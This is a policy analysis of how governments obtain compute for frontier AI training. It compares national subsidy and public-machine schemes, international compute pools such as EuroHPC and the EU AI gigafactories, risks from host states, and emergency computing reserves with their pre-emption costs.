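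Canada has a separate budget of up to C$700 million to help companies build or use new domestic data centres. It promised up to C$240 million of this to Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, to help pay for capacity in a new Canadian data centre. This brings Canada closer to a frontier developer than the access fund does, but the capacity is for Cohere, so a government laboratory would still have to arrange its own access.

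### Japan's building subsidies

Japan subsidises private suppliers to build computing capacity. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government subsidise companies that promise a stable supply of products it has designated as critical, which include cloud services. In April 2024 the economy ministry approved up to ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million) for five companies. Sakura Internet, a hosting company based in Osaka, got the most, up to ¥50.1 billion towards an investment of about ¥100 billion. The next month the ministry approved up to ¥42.1 billion for SoftBank.

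Sakura plans to have about 10,000 accelerators by the end of 2027, so the state is paying about $32,000 per chip. India pays about $4,200 a year for a chip in constant use at the average price, or $21,000 over five years. The Japanese subsidy costs more per chip and is owed even if customers don't use the machines. But it adds machines that might not exist otherwise, whereas India's subsidy depends on suppliers finding the money to build them.

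In return, the supplier must carry out the approved plan and report on its progress, and the minister can withdraw approval if it doesn't follow the plan. The supplier has to provide a service to the Japanese market, but it doesn't have to give a ministry a stated number of chips, a fixed price or priority access. A government that wants those terms has to put them in the subsidy agreement before it pays.

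Japan partly fills the gap with its GENIAC programme, which since 2024 has paid for the compute that selected Japanese developers use to build models. Public money therefore helps both to build some machines and to fund their use. This makes the machines more likely to have customers, but the state can end up paying twice for the same chip-hour.

SoftBank's machines are the most useful for a large job. In July 2025 it said it had more than 10,000 accelerators, including over 4,000 of the newer Blackwell type. The example run would take about 290 days on 4,000 of the Blackwell accelerators. SoftBank also develops its own language models, so a national laboratory that needed the whole system would be competing with SoftBank for it.

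### Publicly funded machines as a comparison

The UK government pays for the machines in its AI Research Resource. The resource's first phase consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators and cost £225 million, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times as powerful by the spring, with AMD chips.

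The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. This unit overstates the machines' capacity for training. The figure of 21 is close to what Isambard-AI's chips can do in 8-bit arithmetic with a speed-up for sparse data that training seldom uses. On that basis, 420 would equal about 106,000 H100s, or 47,000 of Nvidia's B200s. That is enough for a frontier-scale run if most of the chips are in one place, but the roadmap plans a mix of dedicated supercomputers and rented cloud capacity.

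The £1 billion may not be enough. At about $100,000 per chip, the figure implied by Huang's estimate, it would buy some 13,000 of Nvidia's 2025 accelerators, or about 120 AI exaFLOPS. Chips will get faster before 2030, which will close much of the gap, and the government also hopes private partners will design, build and perhaps operate some of the machines. Annual spending is not due to pass £300 million until 2029, so most of the growth will come late. The roadmap dates from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026, so its successors will decide the later spending.

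The resource has separate tracks for general users, who get short projects, and for scientific missions, which get longer ones through themed calls. The roadmap guarantees dedicated access for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each body decides who uses its capacity. The guarantee doesn't specify a number of chips or a share of time, so it's hard to know what either body could demand if the machines were full.

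Start-ups apply to the Sovereign AI Unit, which gives computing time to "a small number of strategically significant AI companies", according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. Applicants must do substantial AI research in the UK. The unit judges their strategic relevance, technical quality, growth prospects and whether they need a lot of compute. The first round of applications has closed. The unit also invests in companies, which creates a potential conflict of interest.

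Because the UK government owns the machines, it can use them to respond quickly to health or security emergencies, as the roadmap says it will, without buying out a commercial partner. It would lack this flexibility under most of the other schemes. The drawback is that the public pays for every idle hour. Idle time has not been the main problem, however, because the country's public systems were routinely oversubscribed before the expansion.

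Canada is also planning a public machine. *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes a programme with one part to build and run the machine and another to support its users. Canada's 2025 budget provided about C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has set up an operations centre to widen access to computing for AI research (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). The foundation's National AI Research Resource pilot has roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents, but they are spread over many systems, so they can support many small projects but no single job that needs anywhere near all of them. European states take a similar route with jointly funded machines.

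### Which schemes could host a frontier-scale run

The table gives the most generous case for each scheme, in which one user has sole use of the largest known machine or allocation. The times are for the example run of 10^26 operations, based on 10^15 useful operations per second for newer chips and 35 percent utilisation for H100-class chips.

| Scheme | Chips | Largest plausible single job | Time for the example run | Cost to the state | Waiting time |
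|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, US | Over 4,000 | About 4,000 | 290 days | Undisclosed | 13 months from announcement to opening |
| Equinox, US | 10,000 planned | 10,000 | 116 days | Undisclosed | Still in planning in mid-2026 |
| Solstice, US | 100,000 planned | 100,000 | 12 days | Undisclosed | No opening date |
| State-bought chips, South Korea | 13,136 | Up to 7,656 | 150 days | 1.46 trillion won | About seven months from budget to first open call |
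| National centre, South Korea | 15,000 planned | 15,000 | 77 days | Minority stake | Opens in 2028 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,231 on offer | 4,096 | 820 days | Usually up to 40% of bills | Ten months from selection to model for Sarvam |
| Compute Access Fund, Canada | None of its own | About 144 for a year | Out of reach | Up to C$300 million | Depends on application rounds |
| Subsidised clouds, Japan | Over 10,000 at SoftBank | About 4,000 | 290 days | Up to half of investment | Depends on the supplier |
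| AI Research Resource, UK | About 6,500 before the 2026 expansion | 5,448 | 610 days | £225 million for Isambard-AI | Depends on calls |

Only Solstice and the South Korean centre are meant to have the 12,900 chips needed to finish in 90 days, and neither is in service. Equinox would come close. The machines already in service can train models like Sarvam's or SK Telecom's, which is what most national programmes are trying to do. These machines can also run many experiments at once.

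The number of chips in a scheme is a poor guide to what one team can do with it. India's scheme lists seven times as many chips as Isambard-AI, but its largest known allocation is smaller. A state that may want to do a large training run should therefore specify the largest single job it can demand, how much notice it must give and how long the job can last, because these terms matter as much as its percentage share.

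Solstice is the best illustration, because its partners have not published how they split its capacity. If the department got only a tenth of the machine as a fixed part, it would have 10,000 chips, and the example run would take nearly four months. If it instead had the right to use the whole machine for a tenth of the year, it could complete three such runs of 12 days each.

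## Computing capacity shared between countries

In a compute pool, several governments pay for a cluster and share its use. Like the partners in Lux and Solstice, they must choose between giving each member a fixed part of the machine and taking turns on it. Pools have an added problem because the machine stands on one member's territory, where it is subject to that member's police and courts and depends on its power grid.

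### Why states pool

A state needs a large cluster for a frontier-scale training run but may not have enough work to fill it the rest of the time. The example run of 10^26 operations takes 90 days on 12,900 chips and costs about $120 million at Axe Compute's three-year price. Renting the same chips all year costs about $490 million. A state with one run a year and few experiments would mostly be paying for idle time, but four such states could share the cluster and use it all year.

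Abecassis and colleagues put more weight on cost. In 2025 they projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. They extrapolated these figures from past growth rates and urged caution in using them. The projections for single runs now look too high for an efficient developer, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. But spending on research compute has kept growing very fast, so the case for pooling is stronger for a multi-year research programme than for a single model.

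### What the members have to agree

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies her principles to AI. One principle is that sharing becomes unstable if members can take without contributing, or if their burdens are unrelated to their benefits. Matching each member's machine time to its share of the costs, as on other shared machines, follows this principle. This is harder when members contribute land, electricity or staff, because a host that overvalues its land gets hours it hasn't paid for.

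Suppose states A, B and C pay 50, 30 and 20 percent of the cost of 20,000 chips, and each wants to do one training run of 24 million chip-hours. The table compares giving each state a fixed part of the machine with letting the states take turns using all of it, in the order A, B, C.

| State | Fixed part | Run finishes with fixed parts | Run finishes with turns | Yearly entitlement to the whole machine |
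|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 chips | Day 100 | Day 50 | 182.5 days |
| B | 6,000 chips | Day 167 | Day 100 | 109.5 days |
| C | 4,000 chips | Day 250 | Day 150 | 73 days |

If they take turns, all three finish sooner, even C, which goes last. But if C went first and A last, A would finish on day 150, 50 days later than with its own fixed part, and it would probably refuse.

The main drawback of taking turns is that two states' researchers cannot use the machine while the third state trains. The members could divide 4,000 chips into fixed shares for experiments and take turns on the other 16,000. Each run would then take about 63 days, and all three states would still finish sooner than with fixed shares alone. C would always have 800 chips. The members should measure turns in delivered chip-hours instead of calendar days, or C will bear the whole loss if the network fails during its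 turn.

Voting rules can give countries that share computing capacity much more or less power than their contributions suggest. For example, country A might pay 50 percent of the cost, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. If votes are proportional to contributions and a decision needs 75 percent, A and B can each block any decision, but C's vote never changes the result. If each country has one vote and a majority decides, B and C can outvote A, even though A pays half the cost.

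Members need rules on who may use each state's computing time, including whether a local subsidiary of a foreign company counts as a national user. A member that paid for a fifth of a networked cluster can't remove that fifth when it leaves. A workable agreement would therefore set a notice period and a buy-out price based on the chips' value at the time, which may be far less than the member paid.

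### How EuroHPC divides its supercomputers

The EU and participating states fund supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Under EuroHPC's 2021 founding regulation, the Union pays up to 50 percent of the purchase and operating costs of the largest machines, which EuroHPC owns. For mid-range machines, which EuroHPC owns jointly with the host side, the Union pays up to 35 percent. The Union's share of computing time is proportional to its payment, so it is also limited to 50 percent on the largest machines and 35 percent on mid-range ones.

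The rest of the computing time goes to the host state, or to a group of states that host the machine together and divide the time among themselves. On LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, the European Union holds half of the time and about ten countries share the other half.

EuroHPC machines must be located in an EU member state. Under the 2021 rules, a state that already hosts a large or mid-range machine must wait at least five years after its selection before competing for a next-generation one, which spreads the machines among member states. After at least five years, EuroHPC can transfer one of its largest machines to the host organisation, which must then pay the machine's remaining value.

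Public bodies use the EU's computing time for free, as do small companies for their own innovation projects. Most users apply through peer review. Commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20 percent of the EU's time. The EU can also ask EuroHPC's director for direct access in an emergency, or for work it considers essential to its security and defence. Regulation 2026/150, which amended the 2021 rules in January 2026, dropped the requirement that the machines focus on civilian applications. This makes it easier for defence ministries to use them.

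JUPITER in Germany, with 24,000 GPUs, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). At the rate assumed earlier for H100-class chips, the example run would take about 140 days on the whole machine or 280 days on half of it. But many scientific projects share JUPITER, and the peer-review system isn't designed to give one team the whole machine for months. France's Alice Recoque, the second European machine of this class, is due in 2027, a year later than Abecassis and colleagues expected.

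### The AI gigafactories

The EU also plans to support up to seven "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each would be about four times as powerful as the EU's largest current data centres. Private consortia would own and run them, and the public side would get a guaranteed share of the computing time.

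The legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which lets the Union pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure or buy machine time of equal value in advance. Participating states must at least match the Union's payment, and the consortium covers everything else, including operating costs. The public side's rights last at least five years. If the Union pays towards construction, EuroHPC owns the Union's part of the machines, but buying time brings no ownership.

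The Commission opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026 and chose the second option. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU and the states commit to buying computing time once a site is working, so the consortium has to raise the money for construction first. This protects taxpayers if a site opens late or not at all, but a promise to buy time later does less than a grant to help a consortium pay for its chips.

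The EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories has a headline budget of about €10 billion in public money and €20 billion in private money. Only €1 billion of EU money is committed so far, and member states must at least match it. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for the years after 2027. Europa Press' *Bruselas abre una convocatoria para crear siete gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that each site can receive up to €500 million or €1 billion of EU money, depending on the type of award, and that 18 member states will buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC.

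These sums look small for seven sites of 100,000 chips each. Under the 17 percent cap, a site needs computing infrastructure worth about €5.9 billion to qualify for the full €1 billion. Divided among seven sites, €30 billion is about €4.3 billion each. At the price South Korea paid per accelerator, 100,000 chips would cost about $8 billion. Either some sites will start well below full size or private investors will have to contribute far more than €20 billion.

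The public share of the time may also be smaller than it seems. If the EU paid 17 percent of the capital cost and the states matched it, together they would be entitled to 34 percent of the time. If they buy time instead, the number of hours depends on the price, which will probably include the operator's electricity, staff and profit. The most that one site could get from the EU and matching national payments is €2 billion, which would pay for roughly 14,000 chips for five years at Axe Compute's five-year price of about $3.70 per chip-hour. But €2 billion is also the total committed so far for all seven sites, enough for about 2,000 chips at each.

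Two thousand chips would take more than a year and a half to finish the example run. If the same chip-hours were used as turns on the whole site, they would cover about three such runs over the five years. As with Solstice, the public side therefore needs a right to use the whole machine at once. The regulation requires priority for EU-funded research projects but doesn't mention such a right. It also allows the EU to hold a Union-wide competition for projects that develop open frontier models and give the winners free computing time.

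The public side has some power over how the owners run a site. A public governance body must approve sensitive access deals with non-EU entities, changes of control, and any move of critical assets out of the EU. Within EuroHPC, states' votes on matters concerning this body are proportional to what each has committed to the site, and a decision needs 75 percent of all votes. If the Union holds half of the votes, as it does in EuroHPC's other gigafactory decisions, states A, B and C from the example would have 25, 15 and 10 percent. The Union could then reach 75 percent with A alone or with B and C together, so C would have some influence, which it would not have in a pool without the Union.

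The consortium still runs the sites day to day and has to find customers for most of the capacity. Open Future objects that the rules exempt big foreign cloud companies' services from some of the sovereignty conditions and let those companies act as anchor customers. The EU wants to depend less on these companies. The objection is a good one, but so little public money is committed that the sites may not be viable without these customers. The chips will also mostly come from American companies, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

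Bids for the EU's seven AI gigafactories were due by 12 November 2026. The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for starting operations, so no government can count on using a gigafactory for a training run before then.

### Two proposals for joint frontier development

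EuroHPC and the gigafactories provide computing time, and each user trains its own model. Two proposals would have states develop frontier models together.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with AI talent and infrastructure but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than its members, because researchers work better together and compute still performs better when concentrated. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and their access and licensing rights would grow with their contributions, as in CERN's funding model. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, without seeking consensus on every decision.

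The blueprint is meant to keep the machines in member states and out of foreign companies' hands, but it leaves the details, including who would own them, to the founding members. They would also decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for all members or release them openly. One argument for the partnership is that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. Those differences could also slow the project, and Abecassis and colleagues admit that slow consensus-building hurt earlier multinational projects.

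*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), a paper posted in July 2025, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. The partners would promise to buy the next generation of chips before its release, build a cluster with them and train a model as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation.

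The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield thinks that making decisions by consensus, one vote per state, or votes weighted by funding would risk deadlock or the US government being outvoted. It is more likely that the US government would decide and consult its allies. This would follow the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's tier reflects its contribution and affects how early it gets aircraft. Users in member countries could access the finished AI model online, or the partnership could send the model's weights to licensed organisations in each country. Those organisations would have to accept monitoring to prevent copying and dangerous modifications.

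| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who gets access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC's largest machines | EuroHPC | The Union and host states, by payment | EuroHPC's board for the Union's time, host states for theirs |
| AI gigafactories | Private consortium | Public side by the time it buys, and commercial customers | Consortium, with some public vetoes |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Left to founders, but not foreign companies | Members, by contribution | Appointed managers under member oversight |
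| Belfield | The partnership, on US soil | Members, by tier, with the US first | The US government |

Belfield assumes that training runs will reach 10^29 operations by about 2030, on clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Algorithms have improved significantly. Many allies could pay for a training run of the size Anthropic now reports themselves, so they have less reason to accept a minor role in an American project. Joining would still give them access to American researchers and unpublished methods, which they may not be able to get with money alone.

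### Whether the host state can take the machine

The main objection to pooling computing capacity is that the host country can keep the machine for itself. It could seize the machine outright, but it is more likely to put its own computing jobs first in an emergency, refuse entry to a partner's engineers, or cut the site's electricity to protect its grid.

The worry that a host country might cut off its partners has some historical support. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and never delivered the aircraft Turkey had ordered. Belfield answers that allies can object and withdraw. But withdrawal is a weak threat once they have paid for a cluster in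 another country, so they should pay in stages.

One way to reduce this risk is to split the machine between countries. If A, B and C each hosted the chips they paid for, B and C would still have 10,000 chips after A seized its site. But training across separate sites is slower. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. At that rate, the 50-day run in the example would take 85 to 115 days across the three sites, while A's site alone could finish it in 100. The slowdown can be much smaller with fast dedicated links, and Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres. The EU allows gigafactories with sites in several countries, but at least one site has to be full-size, so that site's host would keep most of the leverage.

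Legal immunity offers better protection inside the EU than elsewhere. EuroHPC has the EU's privileges and immunities, which shield the Union's property from seizure unless the Court of Justice authorises it. The same court has jurisdiction over hosting agreements. These rules give quite good protection to a supercomputer that EuroHPC owns, but much less to a gigafactory, because the consortium owns the chips and the public side buys time on them. A court case can also easily take more than a year, and by then a training run will be far behind. To secure immunity in Belfield's partnership, the allies would need a new treaty with the United States, and Congress could override it in domestic law with a later statute.

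Each member can also keep its own copy of the code, the data and the partly trained model. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full copy that lets training resume takes up about 14 terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send it in about three hours. With daily copies, a member that lost access would lose at most about a day of training. But each extra copy adds a place from which a spy could steal the model, and a member can't continue training from its copy without another cluster. B and C would need a second site or a standing rental contract large enough to finish the run.

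## Standby reserves for emergencies

A pool member that keeps a second cluster in case its host cuts off access has to pay for that cluster every year, even if the cutoff never happens. It would be cheaper to arrange for machines that normally do other work to switch to the government's jobs in an emergency. The United States did this informally during the COVID-19 pandemic and then planned a permanent version.

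### The COVID-19 consortium

In March 2020, US government agencies, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers supercomputer time and expert help. By October 2021, the consortium had 43 members from several countries, with over 600 petaflops of combined computing power, according to *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a plan from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US agencies. The consortium had reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, on subjects such as the structure of the virus, possible drugs and the delivery of medical supplies.

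A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, so 600 petaflops is the useful speed of about 600 accelerators in the example run of 10^26 operations. The comparison is rough because supercomputer ratings usually refer to 64-bit arithmetic, and many of the same machines can train AI models much faster in 16-bit. But the members' machines were spread across many sites, which suits a hundred separate simulations much better than one large training run.

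The consortium had working procedures within a week, partly because it could use the National Science Foundation's system for reviewing proposals. But it had no formal agreements with its members, so it accepted only open, publishable research. That excluded a lot of work on treatments and patient care, especially by companies. The council thought that simple rules for proprietary work would have made the consortium more useful, and that it should have involved the health and emergency agencies earlier. The consortium's staff took on a heavy extra workload, and other scientific projects had to wait while the computers were used for pandemic research.

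*Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper by US computing researchers, similarly criticizes the consortium as an ad hoc effort that took a lot of work to set up, when any delay can be critical in a pandemic. It treats clean, current data as an even more basic need than computing power.

The consortium moved fast, but its achievements are harder to judge because the council's counts of proposals and projects don't measure how far the results changed treatment or policy.

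### The 2021 blueprint

The council's plan for a National Strategic Computing Reserve would settle in advance most of what the consortium had improvised. A programme office would write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve in foreseeable crises. When a crisis met the criteria, the office would ask a separate federal oversight body to approve activation. It could also ask in a crisis that nobody had planned for. Once activation was approved, the office would review researchers' proposals, match them with suitable machines, and return the machines to normal work afterwards.

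The office would sign agreements with the machines' owners in advance, covering payment and urgent access. It would also hold at least one exercise a year to test the software and introduce the machines' operators to the people who would need the machines in a crisis, such as epidemiologists and hurricane modellers.

The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software to link the machines another $2 million. The main expense would be computing capacity, because agencies would buy about 20 percent more than they otherwise needed. They would use the extra for their own work in normal times and, in return, promise the reserve "a much larger fraction" of the whole system during an emergency. The extra machines are therefore better understood as compensation to the agencies for giving up other machines in an emergency. The council didn't say how large the fraction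 should be, though this largely determines what the reserve could do.

It also left open how binding the promise would be. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of only seven respondents to the government's consultation, argued that providers shouldn't be able to opt out once their machines matched a need. The company sells supercomputers to the government, but its argument is good, because providers that can refuse are most likely to do so when their machines are in greatest demand, which may well be during the emergency.

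### The air fleet and the merchant marine

The council compared its reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the US Merchant Marine, which both let the military use civilian transport. Under the air fleet programme, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines promise aircraft and crews to the Defense Department by contract. They keep flying their normal routes until the department activates one of three stages, each larger than the one before. They then generally have 24 to 48 hours to make an aircraft ready for a mission. In return, the government gives the airlines access to its peacetime transport business and pays for the flights it uses in a crisis.

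The department activated the fleet three times between its founding and 2021:

| Activation | Purpose | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | Gulf War | 9 months |
| February 2003 | Invasion of Iraq | 4 months |
| August 2021 | Evacuation from Afghanistan | Under a month |

In the Gulf War, civilian aircraft carried about two-thirds of the troops and a quarter of the air cargo. In 2021 the department called up only 18 aircraft, which moved evacuees onward from safer bases and did not fly into Kabul. The department has never used the third and largest stage. This is a good record for such a reserve, because the airlines did what was asked and were called rarely enough to keep taking part.

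The merchant marine is made up of civilian ships and sailors, some of which the military can call on in wartime. The government pays some commercial shipowners a yearly fee to keep their ships available. It also owns a reserve fleet that sits in port with small crews and is meant to be ready to sail within days. In a surprise test in 2019, far fewer of the government's sealift ships were ready than military plans assumed. Computers kept idle for emergencies could have the same problem. Machines in daily use are more likely to be ready, because their operators find most faults during ordinary work.

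The air fleet is a closer match for compute, but a government has less to offer cloud companies than it has to offer airlines. A supplier with private customers as large as Google may not give up control of a cluster in exchange for an agency's ordinary cloud business.

### What became of the plan

The government set up a pilot programme office, but there is no evidence that it has a working reserve. The office held its first exercise in August 2024, according to IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), almost three years after the council had recommended at least one a year. Twenty experts, mostly from government agencies and national laboratories, discussed scenarios involving a gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier, but they did not move any computing jobs or take over any machines.

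*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". Participants in the exercise had not settled which crises should activate it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, clearly too many to activate the reserve for each one, but a reserve limited to crises like COVID-19 might never be used. Participants also disagreed about the reserve's purpose. Possible uses ranged from planning evacuation routes, which requires an answer within hours, to researching the effects of volcanic ash, which can take months.

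The participants thought that the technical problems were manageable and that the main obstacle was missing legal authority. Even during a crisis, an agency may need months to get permission to share its machines with another agency, and sometimes it needs a new law. This is disappointing because the council had already named advance agreements in 2021 as a lesson of the pandemic.

Researchers and officials met again in March 2025. According to the *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025), they found a clear need "to create and establish" the reserve and suggested exercises twice a year and a new coordinating body. Manish Parashar, who had helped write the 2021 blueprint, was one of the organisers, so the endorsement was hardly independent. The pilot office's page at NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists no activity after that workshop. The office may have kept working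 without publicising it, but a reserve that depends on many outside providers would be difficult to set up quietly.

### OpenAI's request for strategic compute

OpenAI revived the idea in a different form in May 2026, in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government could use to run the most advanced models. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency stock of oil, but acknowledged that the two differ.

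Lehane's main argument is that an agency that waits for a new model before it orders machines will always be late, because models improve within months but new computing capacity takes much longer to build. His example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which already had the capacity to run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research when the laboratory got access to the model. The delays at Lux and Equinox support this argument.

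The letter is about running models and doesn't mention training them. This greatly affects what the government would need, because a reserve for inference could consist of modest clusters in different places. An operator can start inference on a machine as soon as the model weights are in memory.

Venado was also already in use when it took on a new task, and Lehane asks for dedicated capacity under government control. He seems to want the government to buy or rent a lot of compute for constant use, with some of the flexibility of a reserve. He cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. If all of that money went on data centres at the cost per gigawatt that Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated, it would pay for 150 to 180 megawatts, or about 53,000 to 63,000 accelerators. Lehane doesn't propose a size, a price or rules for activation,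 and he leaves the method to Congress and the administration.

OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, because a government with more machines for running frontier models is a bigger customer for its models. In 2025 it also asked the US government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had also proposed a strategic reserve of the raw materials for AI systems. Around the same time, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of data centres, but she later walked back the remark.

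Senator Elizabeth Warren, in *letter to openai from senator warren*, expressed concern that OpenAI was laying the groundwork for government guarantees. The 2026 letter to Congress contains no request for a guarantee. But a long public contract for capacity can help a supplier borrow much as a guarantee would, so Congress should ask who would build the machines and who would bear the loss if agencies didn't use them.

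### Why compute is unlike oil

Unused chip-hours can't be saved for an emergency, unlike oil, which the US government pumps into salt caverns when supplies are plentiful and can sell in a shortage many years later. A government that leaves 4,000 accelerators idle for a year loses 35 million chip-hours, more than the example run needs, and has no extra chip-hours to use in the second year. At Axe Compute's three-year price of about $4.30 per chip-hour, the idle year costs about $150 million.

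The chips also age. If the speed of new chips doubles every two and a half years, then five years from now 4,000 chips bought today will do the work of 1,000 new ones. To keep up, a reserve has to replace its machines regularly, even if no emergency ever comes. The pilot office uses the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies as its model, which is a better comparison than oil because medicines and masks expire.

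A government could stockpile chips, much as it stockpiles oil, by buying them and leaving them in their boxes. This would help if an export ban or a blockade of Taiwan cut off supplies. But the government would also need an empty data centre with enough power and cooling, and installing a large cluster takes months, so boxed chips make more sense as spares for a cluster that already works.

If an emergency requires computing within days, the government must either keep working machines idle or have the right to take machines from other users, which is called pre-emption. Pre-emption makes the problem of ageing hardware much smaller if the government's right covers whatever machines the provider has at the time.

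### How an operator pauses a training run

Training software can stop and resume because it regularly saves its progress in a checkpoint. The checkpoint has to contain the model weights, the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them, the step the run has reached and its place in the training data.

When the government calls on the cluster, the operator signals the displaced user's software, which finishes its current step. Each accelerator then saves its part of the checkpoint to storage. Once the checkpoint is complete, the operator clears the machines and loads the government's software and data. After the emergency, the displaced job loads its checkpoint and continues from the same step. If it gets back fewer accelerators than before, the software must first redivide the model among them.

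Pausing and restarting a training job costs little. A storage system that accepts 200 gigabytes per second can save the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model in just over a minute. If the operator gives no warning, the user loses all work since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every half-hour, the average loss is 15 minutes, or 5,000 chip-hours on 20,000 chips. If restarting the job took an hour, that would use another 20,000 chip-hours. At $4.30 per chip-hour, the total would be a little over $100,000.

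The wait does far more harm. A company that loses its cluster for seven weeks may release its model after its competitors, and its researchers have no machines for experiments. It can continue the run only if it finds another cluster. Inference is harder to interrupt than training, because people are waiting for the answers and a checkpoint doesn't help them. A sensible operator would stop experiments and training runs first and keep public services running for as long as possible. Some scientific programs don't save checkpoints, so they would have to start again from the beginning.

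### A reserve of 4,000 chips or 24,000

Suppose a provider has 20,000 accelerators and the government pays for 20 percent more, as in the blueprint, which adds 4,000 and brings the fleet to 24,000. The table assumes that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, as in the earlier sizing example. The last two columns cover the time the government takes from the provider's original 20,000 chips, priced at $4.30 per chip-hour.

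| Chips the government takes | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | Chip-hours displaced by the larger run | Value of those hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000, the extra only | 29 days | 290 days | None | None |
| 12,000, half the fleet | 10 days | 96 days | 18.5 million | $80 million |
| 24,000, the whole fleet | 5 days | 48 days | 23 million | $100 million |

The extra chips alone are nearly useless for training a frontier-scale model in a crisis, because most emergencies would be over before the model was ready. Even the whole fleet would take 48 days, so a run of that size makes sense mainly in a long emergency, such as a war or a lasting loss of access to foreign models. Using half the fleet would double the time to 96 days but leave the provider with 12,000 chips, 60 percent of what it had before it joined, so many of its users could continue.

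Most emergency work would be much smaller. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to a ministry's case files, as in the earlier example, would take 4,000 chips about two minutes if the job divided perfectly among them. The job wouldn't divide perfectly, but even a few hundred chips would finish it quickly. The extra capacity is ample for jobs like this, and the delay would come from getting the data and permission to use it, as it did in 2020.

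The blueprint's 20 percent is quite generous to the provider. In a year with T days of full pre-emption, the provider gains the use of 4,000 chips for 365 − T days and loses the use of 20,000 for T days. It breaks even when

4,000 × (365 − T) = 20,000 × T

which gives T = 61 days. A provider could therefore host one 48-day run every year and still come out ahead in chip-hours. If each lost hour does twice as much harm as an extra hour does good, because the interruptions are unplanned, it breaks even at 33 days. This probably explains why the plan might appeal to a public laboratory, which always has more work than machines. A cloud company would need to find customers for the extra chips and persuade all its customers to accept interruptions.

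Pre-emption is usually much cheaper for the government than idle machines. If r is the price per chip-hour, p is the share of the time the reserve is active and D is the compensation for each displaced chip-hour, then idle machines cost less only when

D > r ÷ p

The air fleet was active for about 14 months in its first 70 years, or 1.7 percent of the time. At that rate, with r at $4.30, idle machines would be cheaper only if each displaced hour cost more than about $250, which is hard to believe for most training work. If officials activated the reserve for every regional disaster and used it 20 percent of the time, the threshold would fall to about $22. Activation rules therefore affect the cost of the reserve as much as chip prices do.

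A small reserve of idle machines can still be worth keeping. They're available within minutes, and a provider can't delay handing them over to protect another customer. A cyber defence team might reasonably keep a few hundred accelerators ready to run a model immediately and rely on pre-emption for anything larger. Neither kind of reserve helps if the emergency disables the data centre, a risk that Hewlett Packard Enterprise also raised in the consultation. The government would therefore want agreements in more than one region.

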